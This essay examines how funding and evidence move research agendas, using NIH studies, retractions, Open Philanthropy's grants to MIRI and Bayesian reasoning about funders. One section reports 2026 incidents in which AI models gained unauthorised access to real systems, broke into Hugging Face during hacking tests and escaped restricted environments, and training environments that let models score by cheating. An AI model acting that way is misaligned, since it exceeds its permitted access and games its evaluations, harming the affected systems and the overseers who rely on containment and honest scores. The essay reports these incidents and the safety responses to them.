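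The analyst also had a perfect measure of the evidence, which nobody has in practice. Reviewers and researchers hear about failed experiments and see drafts that never become papers. Suppose, in the version of the model without feedback, that half of the variance in evidence comes from unpublished work that funders and researchers both know about. If the analyst controls only for the published half, she will estimate that $1 million brings in 6.7 researchers instead of five, and that a unit of published evidence directly brings in 3.3 instead of five. This is a reason to be suspicious of any finding that money matters more than evidence in a field where laboratories keep many results private.

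Finally, in the model, a small change in evidence always leads to a small change in money, but many funders have a cut-off. At the NIH, committees of scientists score the applications, and each institute then funds those assigned to it in order of rank until its budget runs out. A disappointing result might not affect a project ranked near the top, but a project near the cut-off could lose its whole grant over an equally disappointing one. An observer who saw a large cut after a minor result might wrongly conclude that the funder had some other motive. On the other hand, projects just above and just below a cut-off can be almost equally promising and still receive very different amounts of money.

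## What does funding do to research direction when no new result lies behind it?

To isolate the effect of money, an analyst needs an outside funding change, which is one unrelated to how promising the research is. A foundation's losses in a stock market crash can cause one. In the model where funders and researchers influence each other, outside funding changes are the term v in the funders' equation.

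Suppose a donor gives an agenda $1 million because she was at school with its founder. The gift attracts researchers, who attract more money, until the agenda has gained about $1.33 million and 6.7 researchers. That is five researchers for each $1 million, or 0.5 in the model's units, which is the true effect that our analyst couldn't find even with perfect data on the evidence. The method works because neither the evidence nor the researchers' own tastes changed, so every new researcher came because of the money, whether from the donor or a later funder.

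Economists call a factor like v an instrument. A good instrument affects researchers only by changing budgets. If news of the gift made the agenda famous, and two more researchers joined for that reason, the analyst would attribute them to the money too and estimate 6.4 researchers for each $1 million instead of five.

### Grants near the cut-off

The NIH's scoring rules create something close to a lottery among the applications nearest the cut-off. Azoulay and colleagues used this to deal with the endogeneity problem in their 2019 study of grants and drug patents.

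One study divided medical research into narrow areas, each combining a disease, a scientific field and a year. One concern was that the success of the cancer drug Gleevec may have led both the NIH and drug companies to invest more in research on how cancer cells signal to each other.

Azoulay and colleagues looked at NIH grant applications in a narrow band around the cut-off. Suppose ten applications from one research area fall in the band. If success there is a matter of luck, we would expect the NIH to fund five. If it funds seven, the area has received a windfall of two grants for no scientific reason, and any extra patents that follow are probably due to the money. They estimated that an extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. They got similar estimates without using the windfalls, by adjusting for lasting differences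 between areas and for trends in each disease and field. This suggests that those adjustments removed most of the bias.

The study is good evidence that funding can have an effect even when it wasn't prompted by a new result. But it measured patents by companies, so it doesn't show whether the scientists who won the grants changed what they worked on.

The design would be hard to repeat in alignment. UK AISI's Alignment Project had only 101 full proposals in its first round. Even if the institute released every score, perhaps 20 proposals would lie close to the cut-off, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. A moderation board also helped assess the proposals, and if it could tell which of two similar proposals was better, success near the cut-off wasn't a matter of luck.

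### How much money it takes to change a scientist's direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much grant money it takes to make up for a scientist having to move away from their earlier work. He used the NIH's targeted calls, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. A scientist who already works on the topic gives up little by applying, while one who works on something else has to decide whether the chance of a grant is worth the change. Myers based his estimate on how strongly scientists responded to the amount of money and to the distance between the topic and their earlier work.

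Myers measured distance by comparing the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm from the National Library of Medicine. The algorithm gives two documents a high score if they share many topics, especially rare ones. Suppose one document in ten discusses viruses and one in a thousand discusses Zika. If two documents give both topics equal emphasis, Zika will add 100 times as much to their score as viruses will.

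The data contained about 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in only about one in 1,800. Larger sums attracted more applicants, but similarity mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In several versions of Myers's analysis, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in similarity raised the chance of applying three to nine times as much as an increase of one standard deviation in money.

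His main finding is that a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from her earlier work. Expected funding is a grant's size multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a 10% chance of winning $500,000 for a project close to her past work would need a 10% chance of $2 million, or a 40% chance of $500,000, to prefer a project that much further away.

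The change of direction this buys is small. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in the same species, while the average next project would be more like a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The difference between these two projects is about one standard deviation. The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. Myers left that figure out of the published abstract, so the fourfold increase is the better one to use.

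The price is high partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000. Scientists also have specialised knowledge that may be less useful elsewhere, and many prefer their own topic. Their work may also have less influence after a move. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, an early version of a study that *Nature* published in 2025, found that the impact of research declines the further scientists move from their past focus. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which is anonymous, praised the data but suggested that changing journal preferences or the timing of rewards might explain some of the decline. The evaluator also wanted more on the benefits of changing topic. Even if the true penalty is smaller, a scientist who expects one will want more money before she moves.

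### Are targeted calls really outside changes?

The NIH doesn't choose the topics of its calls at random, and its staff told Myers that politics was part of how they chose. Members of Congress regularly ask for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patients' groups, and the diseases with the most lobbying also tend to offer more scientific opportunities. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, for example, the virus appeared in both a congressional spending request and an NIH call. If the outbreak was already drawing scientists to Zika, Myers would overestimate how much the money attracted them.

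The staff also said they used calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the NIH had no active grants. Scientists may have been avoiding some of those areas for good reasons, which would lead Myers to underestimate the effect of money. Even the Zika call was a less direct response to Congress than it looks, since it covered countermeasures against a long list of pathogens.

The model, in which $1 million really brings in five researchers, shows how much this might matter. If each extra $1 million from a supposedly outside source tends to go to agendas whose evidence is 0.2 units stronger than average, the analyst will estimate that it brings in 5.6 researchers. If it tends to go to agendas whose evidence is 0.2 units weaker, she will estimate four. Myers's estimate could be wrong in either direction, but only a strong bias could produce an estimate of a fourfold increase if the true increase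 were small.

These changes may not last. Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Myers reported that the winners published more than the losers, and on subjects closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who wants a lasting change in an agenda may therefore have to keep funding it.

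It may take less money to redirect alignment researchers than biomedical scientists. Someone who leaves interpretability for AI control can often keep using the same models and much of the same code, and has no laboratory instruments to replace. Myers also studied people who choose their own topics, whereas a manager at an AI company can reassign ten engineers without offering them grants, although some may leave if they dislike the new agenda. His fourfold figure is therefore most relevant to academics whom a foundation hopes to attract into alignment, and even for them it is a rough guide because it comes from another field.

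### What grant winners do next

Popp and colleagues compared energy scientists who won grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation (NSF) with matched scientists. Winners moved furthest towards the grant topic under ARPA-E, an energy research programme that explicitly tries to bring new scientists into clean energy. They moved less under general NSF calls.

This result is compatible with Myers's finding that scientists are expensive to move, because most of the scientists in his data ignored any given call, whereas Popp and colleagues followed people who had applied and won. A call can be too small to tempt most scientists and still redirect the few who want it. ARPA-E's winners may also have started further from clean energy, which would have left them more room to move toward it. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that $1 million from ARPA-E would change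 research direction more than $1 million from the NSF if both funded the same people.

Grants that draw researchers into one topic also set back others. The Sloan Foundation's *Syracuse University*, a description of the grant behind the study, raises the possibility that established researchers speed up work in a new area by abandoning their old one. If a foundation draws ten people from interpretability into control, it has shifted both agendas, and an observer who looks only at interpretability might think those ten had lost faith in it.

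Matching removes some of the endogeneity in such studies. Suppose a laboratory reports a better battery material and the government responds with a call for battery research. Scientists who read the report also start moving towards batteries on their own. If grant winners move ten points closer to batteries on some scale, and matched scientists without the grant move four, the estimated effect of the money is only six points, so a result that influences both groups equally does not bias the estimate.

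Matching still can't correct for what the winners already planned to do. If they would have moved seven points without a grant, the grant moved them only three more, and the comparison's estimate is twice the true effect.

Even with a perfect match, the comparison would show only that the winners moved because of their grants. The government issued the call because of the new battery material, so the money would be a mediator between a result and the scientists' response to it. To find out what funding does when no result lies behind it, the analyst also has to know why the government issued the call.

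### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Alignment research depends on a few rich donors. Many of their fortunes depend on AI companies, whose share prices respond to progress in AI. The same progress can make an alignment agenda look more urgent or more feasible, so donations and researchers' interest may rise for the same reason, even when donations rise because donors have become richer.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX took away research funding for reasons unrelated to any new finding about alignment. The FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022, supported research meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. When FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that they would probably be unable to honour their commitments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's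 summary of a Reuters report. Some grantees lost money the fund had promised them, while others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to.

The totals are uncertain. *Future Fund*, a page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, says the fund made around $100 million in grants across all its causes. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives about $160 million in commitments, which may include grants the fund never paid. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, citing the New York Times, says FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million went to Anthropic, leaving roughly $30 million for all the others. The article also says the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety.

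The collapse of FTX affected many alignment agendas at once, and there doesn't seem to be a public count of how much each one lost. This makes it hard to compare agendas that lost more funding with those that lost less. If every agenda lost the same share of its budget, there would be no less affected agenda to use for comparison. Comparing the field before and after the collapse is also difficult, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which drew a great deal of attention to AI. If the number of alignment researchers rose over the next year, it might still have risen faster with the lost grants.

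Comparing agendas that lost different shares of their funding would help separate the effect of funding from that of ChatGPT. Suppose one agenda lost 40% of its budget and another lost 10%. Over the next year, the first agenda's staff shrank by 15% while the second's grew by 5%. If ChatGPT helped both equally, the 30-point difference in funding would account for the 20-point difference in staff growth. But with only two agendas, a single disappointing paper about the first could account for the whole difference instead. An analyst would need many agendas, so that the effects of their individual results could roughly cancel out. She would also have to check that the Future Fund hadn't given most to agendas that were about to grow or shrink anyway.

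Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from groups that had lost grants and, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the announcement, judged them by its usual standards of cost-effectiveness, with a higher bar. If it replaced the lost grants of the most promising agendas and left the others to shrink, the final budgets would again depend on how promising the research was. An analyst should therefore use the amount each agenda originally lost as the instrument, not the amount still missing after the emergency grants.

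The collapse may also have affected researchers in ways other than cutting their budgets. Some feared that a court would take back money they had already received, and a researcher with that fear might look for a safer job even if her agenda was still well funded. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for the career transitions of Future Fund grantees, so some of them were at least planning to move. Its page on these grants doesn't break down the total by agenda. To learn more from the collapse, someone would have to match the Future Fund's grants to particular agendas, find out how much of each group's budget had come from the fund, and trace where the staff went.

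## How do research results change what funders and laboratories spend?

An outside funding change shows how money affects research while the evidence stays the same. To measure how evidence affects spending, an analyst needs a result that arrives for reasons unrelated to anyone's budget. Retractions come close, because they usually result from a mistake or fraud in one laboratory and have little to do with what funders want to pay for. When a journal retracts a paper, many scientists learn at about the same time that a finding they may have relied on is unreliable.

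Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, studied 1,104 biomedical papers retracted by the end of 2009. For each one, they found articles on very similar topics, using the National Library of Medicine algorithm that Myers used to measure distance. They left out articles that shared an author with the retracted paper, because readers might avoid a disgraced scientist's other work whatever its topic. Their controls were the articles just before and after each related article in the same journal issue.

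The controls matter because citations to an article rise and fall with its age even without a retraction. Suppose a related article gets 20 citations a year before the retraction and 15 a year afterwards, while the control articles in the same journal go from 20 to 16. Only the gap between 15 and 16, a fall of about 6%, counts as an effect of the retraction.

After retractions, citations to related articles fell by 5.7% on average, compared with 69% for the retracted papers. The loss to any one related article is small, but each field has dozens of them. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the average field lost 75 citations, equivalent to losing one paper from the top 7%. Citations to related articles and controls had followed similar paths before the retractions, so fraud and error don't seem to occur mainly in fields that are already declining. Afterwards, the gap between the two groups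 kept widening.

Citations to related papers fell, though they could easily have risen if scientists who could no longer use the retracted paper had relied more on those papers. A few scientists did turn to related work. Citations to older articles that the retracted paper had cited rose by about 6%, apparently because scientists who stayed in the field went back to earlier, sounder work. But more scientists seem to have left the field, and the study can't show where they went.

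### Funding fell by more than publications

Azoulay and colleagues also looked at new papers and NIH grants. Of the 589 retractions that left no valid result to build on, they dropped 24 whose fields were less than five years old at the time, and compared the fields around the other 565 with fields around neighbouring articles from the same journals. After a retraction, the number of new papers fell by about 27% relative to the comparison fields, the number of NIH grants by about 68%, and the grant dollars by about 74%. The 95% ranges for papers (roughly 11% to 39%) and dollars (roughly 66% to 81%) don't overlap.

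These fields are tiny, averaging about four papers and one NIH grant a year, so a fall of 74% doesn't mean a whole discipline lost three quarters of its money. The figure is also hard to interpret because the study counts a grant towards a field only if it leads to a paper in that field within three years. Suppose a field has four equal NIH grants. Even if the NIH renews all four after a retraction, the field's measured funding will fall by half if two of the scientists start writing about something else.

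Part of the 74% may therefore be researchers who changed topic and took their grants with them. The funding data also end in 2007, and at least half of the 589 retractions came in 2004 or later, so those retractions have at most three years of grant data after them. It would be risky to conclude that funders react more strongly to bad news than researchers do.

The study is still good evidence that a result can reduce both the research and the funding in a field. It doesn't show how much of the fall in research happened because funders withdrew. Some scientists may have read the retraction notice and moved on, and others may have wanted to stay but couldn't get a grant.

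### Did scientists learn something, or fear for their reputations?

Scientists might leave a field after a retraction because they have learned that the field is less promising than they thought. Jan-Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported spectacular results with transistors made from organic materials. His results were fraudulent. Later attempts to build on them suggested that nobody could get the effect with those materials, so scientists who abandoned that line of research were probably right to do so.

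Scientists might also leave because they fear what their colleagues will think. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The journal retracted his paper within a year, South Korea cut its investment in stem cell research for five years, and scientists elsewhere avoided his ideas. In 2007 Harvard researchers showed that some of his lesser claims contained useful insights into other ways of making such cells.

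Citations and funding would fall whether scientists left a field because they had learned something or because they were protecting their reputations. The first motive would have freed money and effort for better research, while the second may have left a promising field with too little of both. Azoulay and colleagues made several comparisons to tell the motives apart.

| Comparison | Change in citations to related articles |
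|---|---|
| Retracted findings still valid | No clear change |
| Retracted findings in doubt | 8.7% fall |
| Retracted findings clearly invalid | 6.2% fall |
| Clearly invalid because of an honest mistake | No clear change |
| Clearly invalid because of fraud | 7.8% fall |
| Clearly invalid, citations from academics | 5.3% fall |
| Clearly invalid, citations from companies | No clear change |

The retractions that left findings valid are evidence that scientists respond to learning which findings are unreliable. Most of these papers involved plagiarism or publishing the same work twice, which is also embarrassing. If scientists were only avoiding scandal, we would expect them to have avoided these fields a little too, but they did not.

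In this comparison, retractions for fraud and for honest mistakes both left nothing valid to build on, but only fraud drove people away from related work. This is evidence that reputation explains the fall, but it isn't conclusive. After a fraud, scientists might reasonably suspect that more of the field's results are fake, or that someone cheated because honest experiments weren't working. Azoulay and colleagues were sceptical of such explanations, partly because the fall was about 14% in fields that had recently been growing fast and about 3% in others. A field attracting many new papers doesn't look exhausted, though it could still contain undiscovered fraud.

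The comparison with companies assumes that a drug company cares less than a university scientist about academic status, and will keep working in a tainted field if it might lead to a product. Academics and companies both cut their citations to the retracted papers by about 73%, but only academics noticeably cut their citations to related work.

Company scientists cut their citations less than academics did, and not just because they may do more applied research, where it could be easier to switch sources. Azoulay and colleagues tested this explanation by separating out articles cited in patents, which are more likely to be of practical use. Academics, like companies, hardly avoided those articles. Among the rest, which made up over 90% of the related work, academics cut their citations by about 7% and companies by less than 1%.

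Azoulay and colleagues concluded that concern for status plays an important part, but they couldn't tell from their data how much each motive mattered. All of these comparisons use citations, so they don't directly explain the fall in NIH money. The scientists on the NIH's scoring committees may have learned the same lessons or shared the same fears as everyone else. Some scientists may also have decided not to apply because they expected a hostile committee.

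### Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

A retraction is at least a clear sign that something has gone wrong, but funders of alignment research often have to judge work that few people understand. Open Philanthropy had this problem with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. MIRI's main agenda, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical and dealt with how to design AI systems whose reasoning people can rely on.

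In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five papers or results. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written ones. The advisers included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who is now Anthropic's chief executive. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then discussed it for a day.

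Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of one paper. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work overall to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. The advisers thought the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

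Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. It thought its own assessment might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to judge the results. It also wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field. Part of the grant recognised MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI the right values, and part compensated MIRI's staff for their time spent on the review.

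The fifth result was about "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has worked out whether they are true. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi might give it a 10% chance of being a 7, and should revise that estimate sensibly as they learn more mathematics. MIRI hadn't yet written up the result and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

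A year later, in October 2017, with the logical induction result now public, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It explained that a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding, and who was also interested in AI safety, had reviewed the work very positively. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic. Its technical advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

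A funder can reasonably multiply a grant because of one review while remaining sceptical. Before the 2016 review, MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, a lukewarm review was weak evidence and an enthusiastic one was much stronger. Suppose a funder gives MIRI's research a 5% chance of being extremely valuable, and a leading researcher would be enthusiastic about it 15% of the time if it were and 5% of the time if it weren't. A lukewarm review should then lower the funder's estimate to about 4.5%, while an enthusiastic one should raise it to about 14%. The funder would still think the research probably wasn't extremely valuable, but a 14% chance could justify a much larger grant.

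The calculation assumes that the funder asked one researcher. If it had asked ten, and nine were lukewarm and one enthusiastic, the estimate would be only about 5.5%. Open Philanthropy didn't report how many comparable researchers it had approached. The academics it consulted in 2016 had read different papers, so their lukewarm reviews don't simply cancel out the new review.

The increase also had a cause unrelated to logical induction. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in AI safety and feared that a large one to MIRI would signal a stronger endorsement than it intended. By 2017 it had made several others and was less worried. It cited both reasons without saying how much of the $3.75 million was due to each. Even without the review, the reduced concern about signalling might have led it to give MIRI more than $500,000, though probably not $3.75 million.

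Other donors affected the amount too. Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI was $1.25 million a year, half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the increase was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere, because Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's funding.

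### Did MIRI's money fall before its agenda did?

Open Philanthropy made two more large grants to MIRI but explained them in less detail. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes a grant of $2.65 million over two years, including money Open Philanthropy added that November. In April 2020 it gave another $7.7 million over two years. Both times it saw much the same advantages and disadvantages as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy cited no new research result for the 2020 grant, so the public record doesn't show whether the committee had become more optimistic about MIRI's research or had some other reason to spend more.

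MIRI (2020) called this Open Philanthropy grant its largest to date. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it brought the funder's support to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. About $1.46 million of the grant was to come from a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. When Open Philanthropy decided not to pursue the partnership, other funders covered his share, so MIRI received the same amount.

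These grants were all for general support, so MIRI could choose which research to spend them on. Early in 2017, before Open Philanthropy's first large grant, MIRI had begun a set of new research directions, which became its largest focus. It aimed to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment that developers use to train neural networks. MIRI (2019) reported during that December's fundraiser that donations had also helped it double its research team in two years. The logical induction review had therefore helped to fund a different line of research, most of which MIRI kept private.

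In December 2020, eight months after its largest grant, MIRI published *2020 updates and strategy*. It quotes Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, saying that the new directions had "largely failed" because neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep focusing their main efforts there. Soares didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's own mistakes, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the underlying theory.

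MIRI's funding had not fallen first. By December 2020, it had received $4.38 million for the year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. That was roughly $1 million less than it expected to spend, but most of the spending above its central forecast came from moving staff and other precautions against COVID. MIRI (2020) described its funding situation as "good" and chose not to hold a fundraiser until it had firmer plans. It expected to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021, so it wasn't planning for a sharp fall in income.

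MIRI might still have acted because it expected to lose funding later. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had warned that in two or three years it probably wouldn't keep renewing its support without a stronger case for the research, but it had since made three larger grants, the latest covering 2021. The grants were also for general support, so MIRI could drop one line of research without returning any money.

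Soares said this was because the research was going too slowly. He saw the field as working to a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. A project that needs 20 more years may be worth pursuing if AGI is 30 years away, but not if it is 15 years away. He and others at MIRI now thought the project was less worth pursuing, but they still had some hope in the theory and had not rejected its central ideas.

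The pandemic may have helped MIRI change direction. Many of its researchers had moved to quieter, more rural places, where they lived and worked together. MIRI found that this led to faster feedback and more changes of plan, the biggest of which was the change of direction. Its evidence may have been good, but outsiders have seen too little of the research to check. They can check MIRI's finances, which rule out the simplest financial explanation.

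The shift was also partial. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 directions and others explored new ones. MIRI continued its more public theoretical research, including work related to Agent Foundations, the agenda that had produced logical induction. It was still pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, so its leaders weren't switching to an agenda they expected to succeed.

### What laboratories moved after the incidents of 2026

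AI companies can respond to evidence much faster than foundations. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. A testing company had left internet access open by mistake. On 4 August, UK AISI reported another incident, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online during a test.

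In response, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it did so because it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. Anthropic used the pause to build a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a human.

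Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. It stopped using higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a similar monitor. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off until staff could review them or an updated monitor was ready. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behaviour and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage it.

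Some of Anthropic's largest changes came before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than its reviewers could check them. It found problems in over 10% of them, including tasks on which a model could get a high score by cheating. In early April it also began a company-wide effort to improve security, because its models were becoming a target for well-resourced attackers and its exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. The product teams paused work on most new features.

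Anthropic's temporary reassignment of 150 engineers began more than three months before the company disclosed the summer's cyber incidents, so the incidents can't explain it. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* makes the move look like a response by listing it among the changes Anthropic was making after the incidents. Anthropic had set conditions for each team to return to its previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Because the move was temporary, it alone wasn't an agenda shift.

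OpenAI had a more serious incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to both the incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

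OpenAI used the pause in its large training run to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new, more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August under stricter security and safety requirements, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

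Another pause came later that month, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

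On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would start training its next major model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before it trained the next generation of models, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

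## How much should a researcher learn from a funder's decision?

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. Other researchers knew about the larger grant but could not see the enthusiastic review behind it. Anyone deciding whether to work on MIRI's agenda had to judge how much the grant should change their mind.

A funder's decision can be evidence about a research agenda, because the funder may have read unpublished results or commissioned a confidential review. But it is evidence only to the extent that the funder would have decided differently if that private information had been different. If a foundation has to spend its budget by December and would have funded the agenda whatever its reviewers wrote, a researcher can't learn anything about the reviews from the grant.

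### Counting the same result twice

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To update on the observation, we multiply our odds by the ratio. Suppose a researcher gives 1:1 odds that an agenda is productive. Then someone publishes a result that is three times as probable if the agenda is productive as if it isn't. Her odds are now 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

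A funder reads the same result and commissions a confidential review. Suppose 60% of productive agendas would get a favourable review, compared with 30% of unproductive ones, whatever the published result. A favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 2:1. If the funder makes grants only after favourable reviews, the researcher can infer from a grant that the review was favourable, and her odds that the agenda is productive should rise from 3:1 (75%) to 6:1 (86%). A refusal should lower her estimate to 63%.

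The funder's own odds are also 6:1 if it started at 1:1, but only the 2:1 from the review is new to the researcher. The rest comes from the published result, which she has already counted. If she heard the funder's odds and multiplied her 3:1 by them, she would count that result twice and get 18:1, or 95%, which is too high.

If the funder made the grant only because its budget had grown, her odds should stay at 3:1. Real grants often depend on both the budget and the agenda's merits. Suppose the funder backs every agenda with a favourable review and, because it has money to spare, half of those with unfavourable ones. If it then funds 80% of productive agendas and 65% of unproductive ones, a grant has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2:1 and should raise her estimate from 75% to 79%.

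### Is evidence of evidence always evidence?

The researcher never sees the funder's review, but she has evidence that the funder has evidence. In 2007 the philosopher Richard Feldman proposed the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence". Eder and Brössel quote his example of two detectives in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*. One detective has evidence against a suspect called Lefty, and the other has evidence against Righty. If the two cases are about equally strong and each detective learns what kind of evidence the other has, both should suspend judgment, even if neither has seen the other's file.

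The slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" isn't true in general. Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, imagines that someone draws a card from a standard deck and John knows which one. If we learn that the card is black, the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. That knowledge would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace stays at 1 in 13.

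If a foundation hires an interpretability expert, it becomes more likely to have a strong favourable review of a particular interpretability agenda, but also more likely to have a strong unfavourable one, so news of the hire shouldn't change anyone's view of the agenda.

In another of Fitelson's examples, Joe has a full head of white hair. This suggests that he is over 35, and men over 35 are more likely to be bald, but Joe clearly isn't. A researcher who knows that a benchmark has a bug can be in the same position. A grant may be good evidence that the funder has seen an impressive score on that benchmark, but she already knows that the score is worthless.

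Philosophers have tried to repair the slogan. Roche, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, defends it for cases of "screening-off", where the more direct evidence makes the indirect evidence redundant, as a barometer reading is redundant once we know the air pressure. A grant fits this description if it matters only because of the review behind it. In Feldman's preferred version, someone with evidence that another person has evidence for a claim must also have some evidence for the claim. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, defended this version against Fitelson, but only because they thought it trivially true. Someone who knows that a card is black, for example, also knows that it is either black or an ace, and that weaker fact, taken alone, raises the chance of an ace to 1 in 7. Comesaña and Tal proposed a different version, which Moretti (2016) rejects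 in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks that Moretti's objection fails but that a different one succeeds.

A researcher can ask how likely the grant would be if the agenda were productive and how likely if it weren't, even while philosophers disagree about whether evidence of evidence is evidence. Comparing the two probabilities already allows for cases like the black card. To estimate them well, she has to know something about how the funder thinks. Eder and Brössel argue that evidence of evidence is evidence about someone's state of mind, including what they have observed and how they reason from it. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought in 2016 that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. A researcher who expected transformative AI much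 later could have accepted all their technical criticisms and still learned less from the small grant than someone who shared their forecast.

### When funders copy each other

Suppose two more funders back the agenda from the first example. If each commissioned its own independent and equally informative review, the researcher's odds should rise from 6:1 to 24:1, or 96%. If they just copied the first funder, her odds should stay at 6:1. From the outside she sees three grants in both cases, so she could easily be 96% confident when the evidence supports only 86%.

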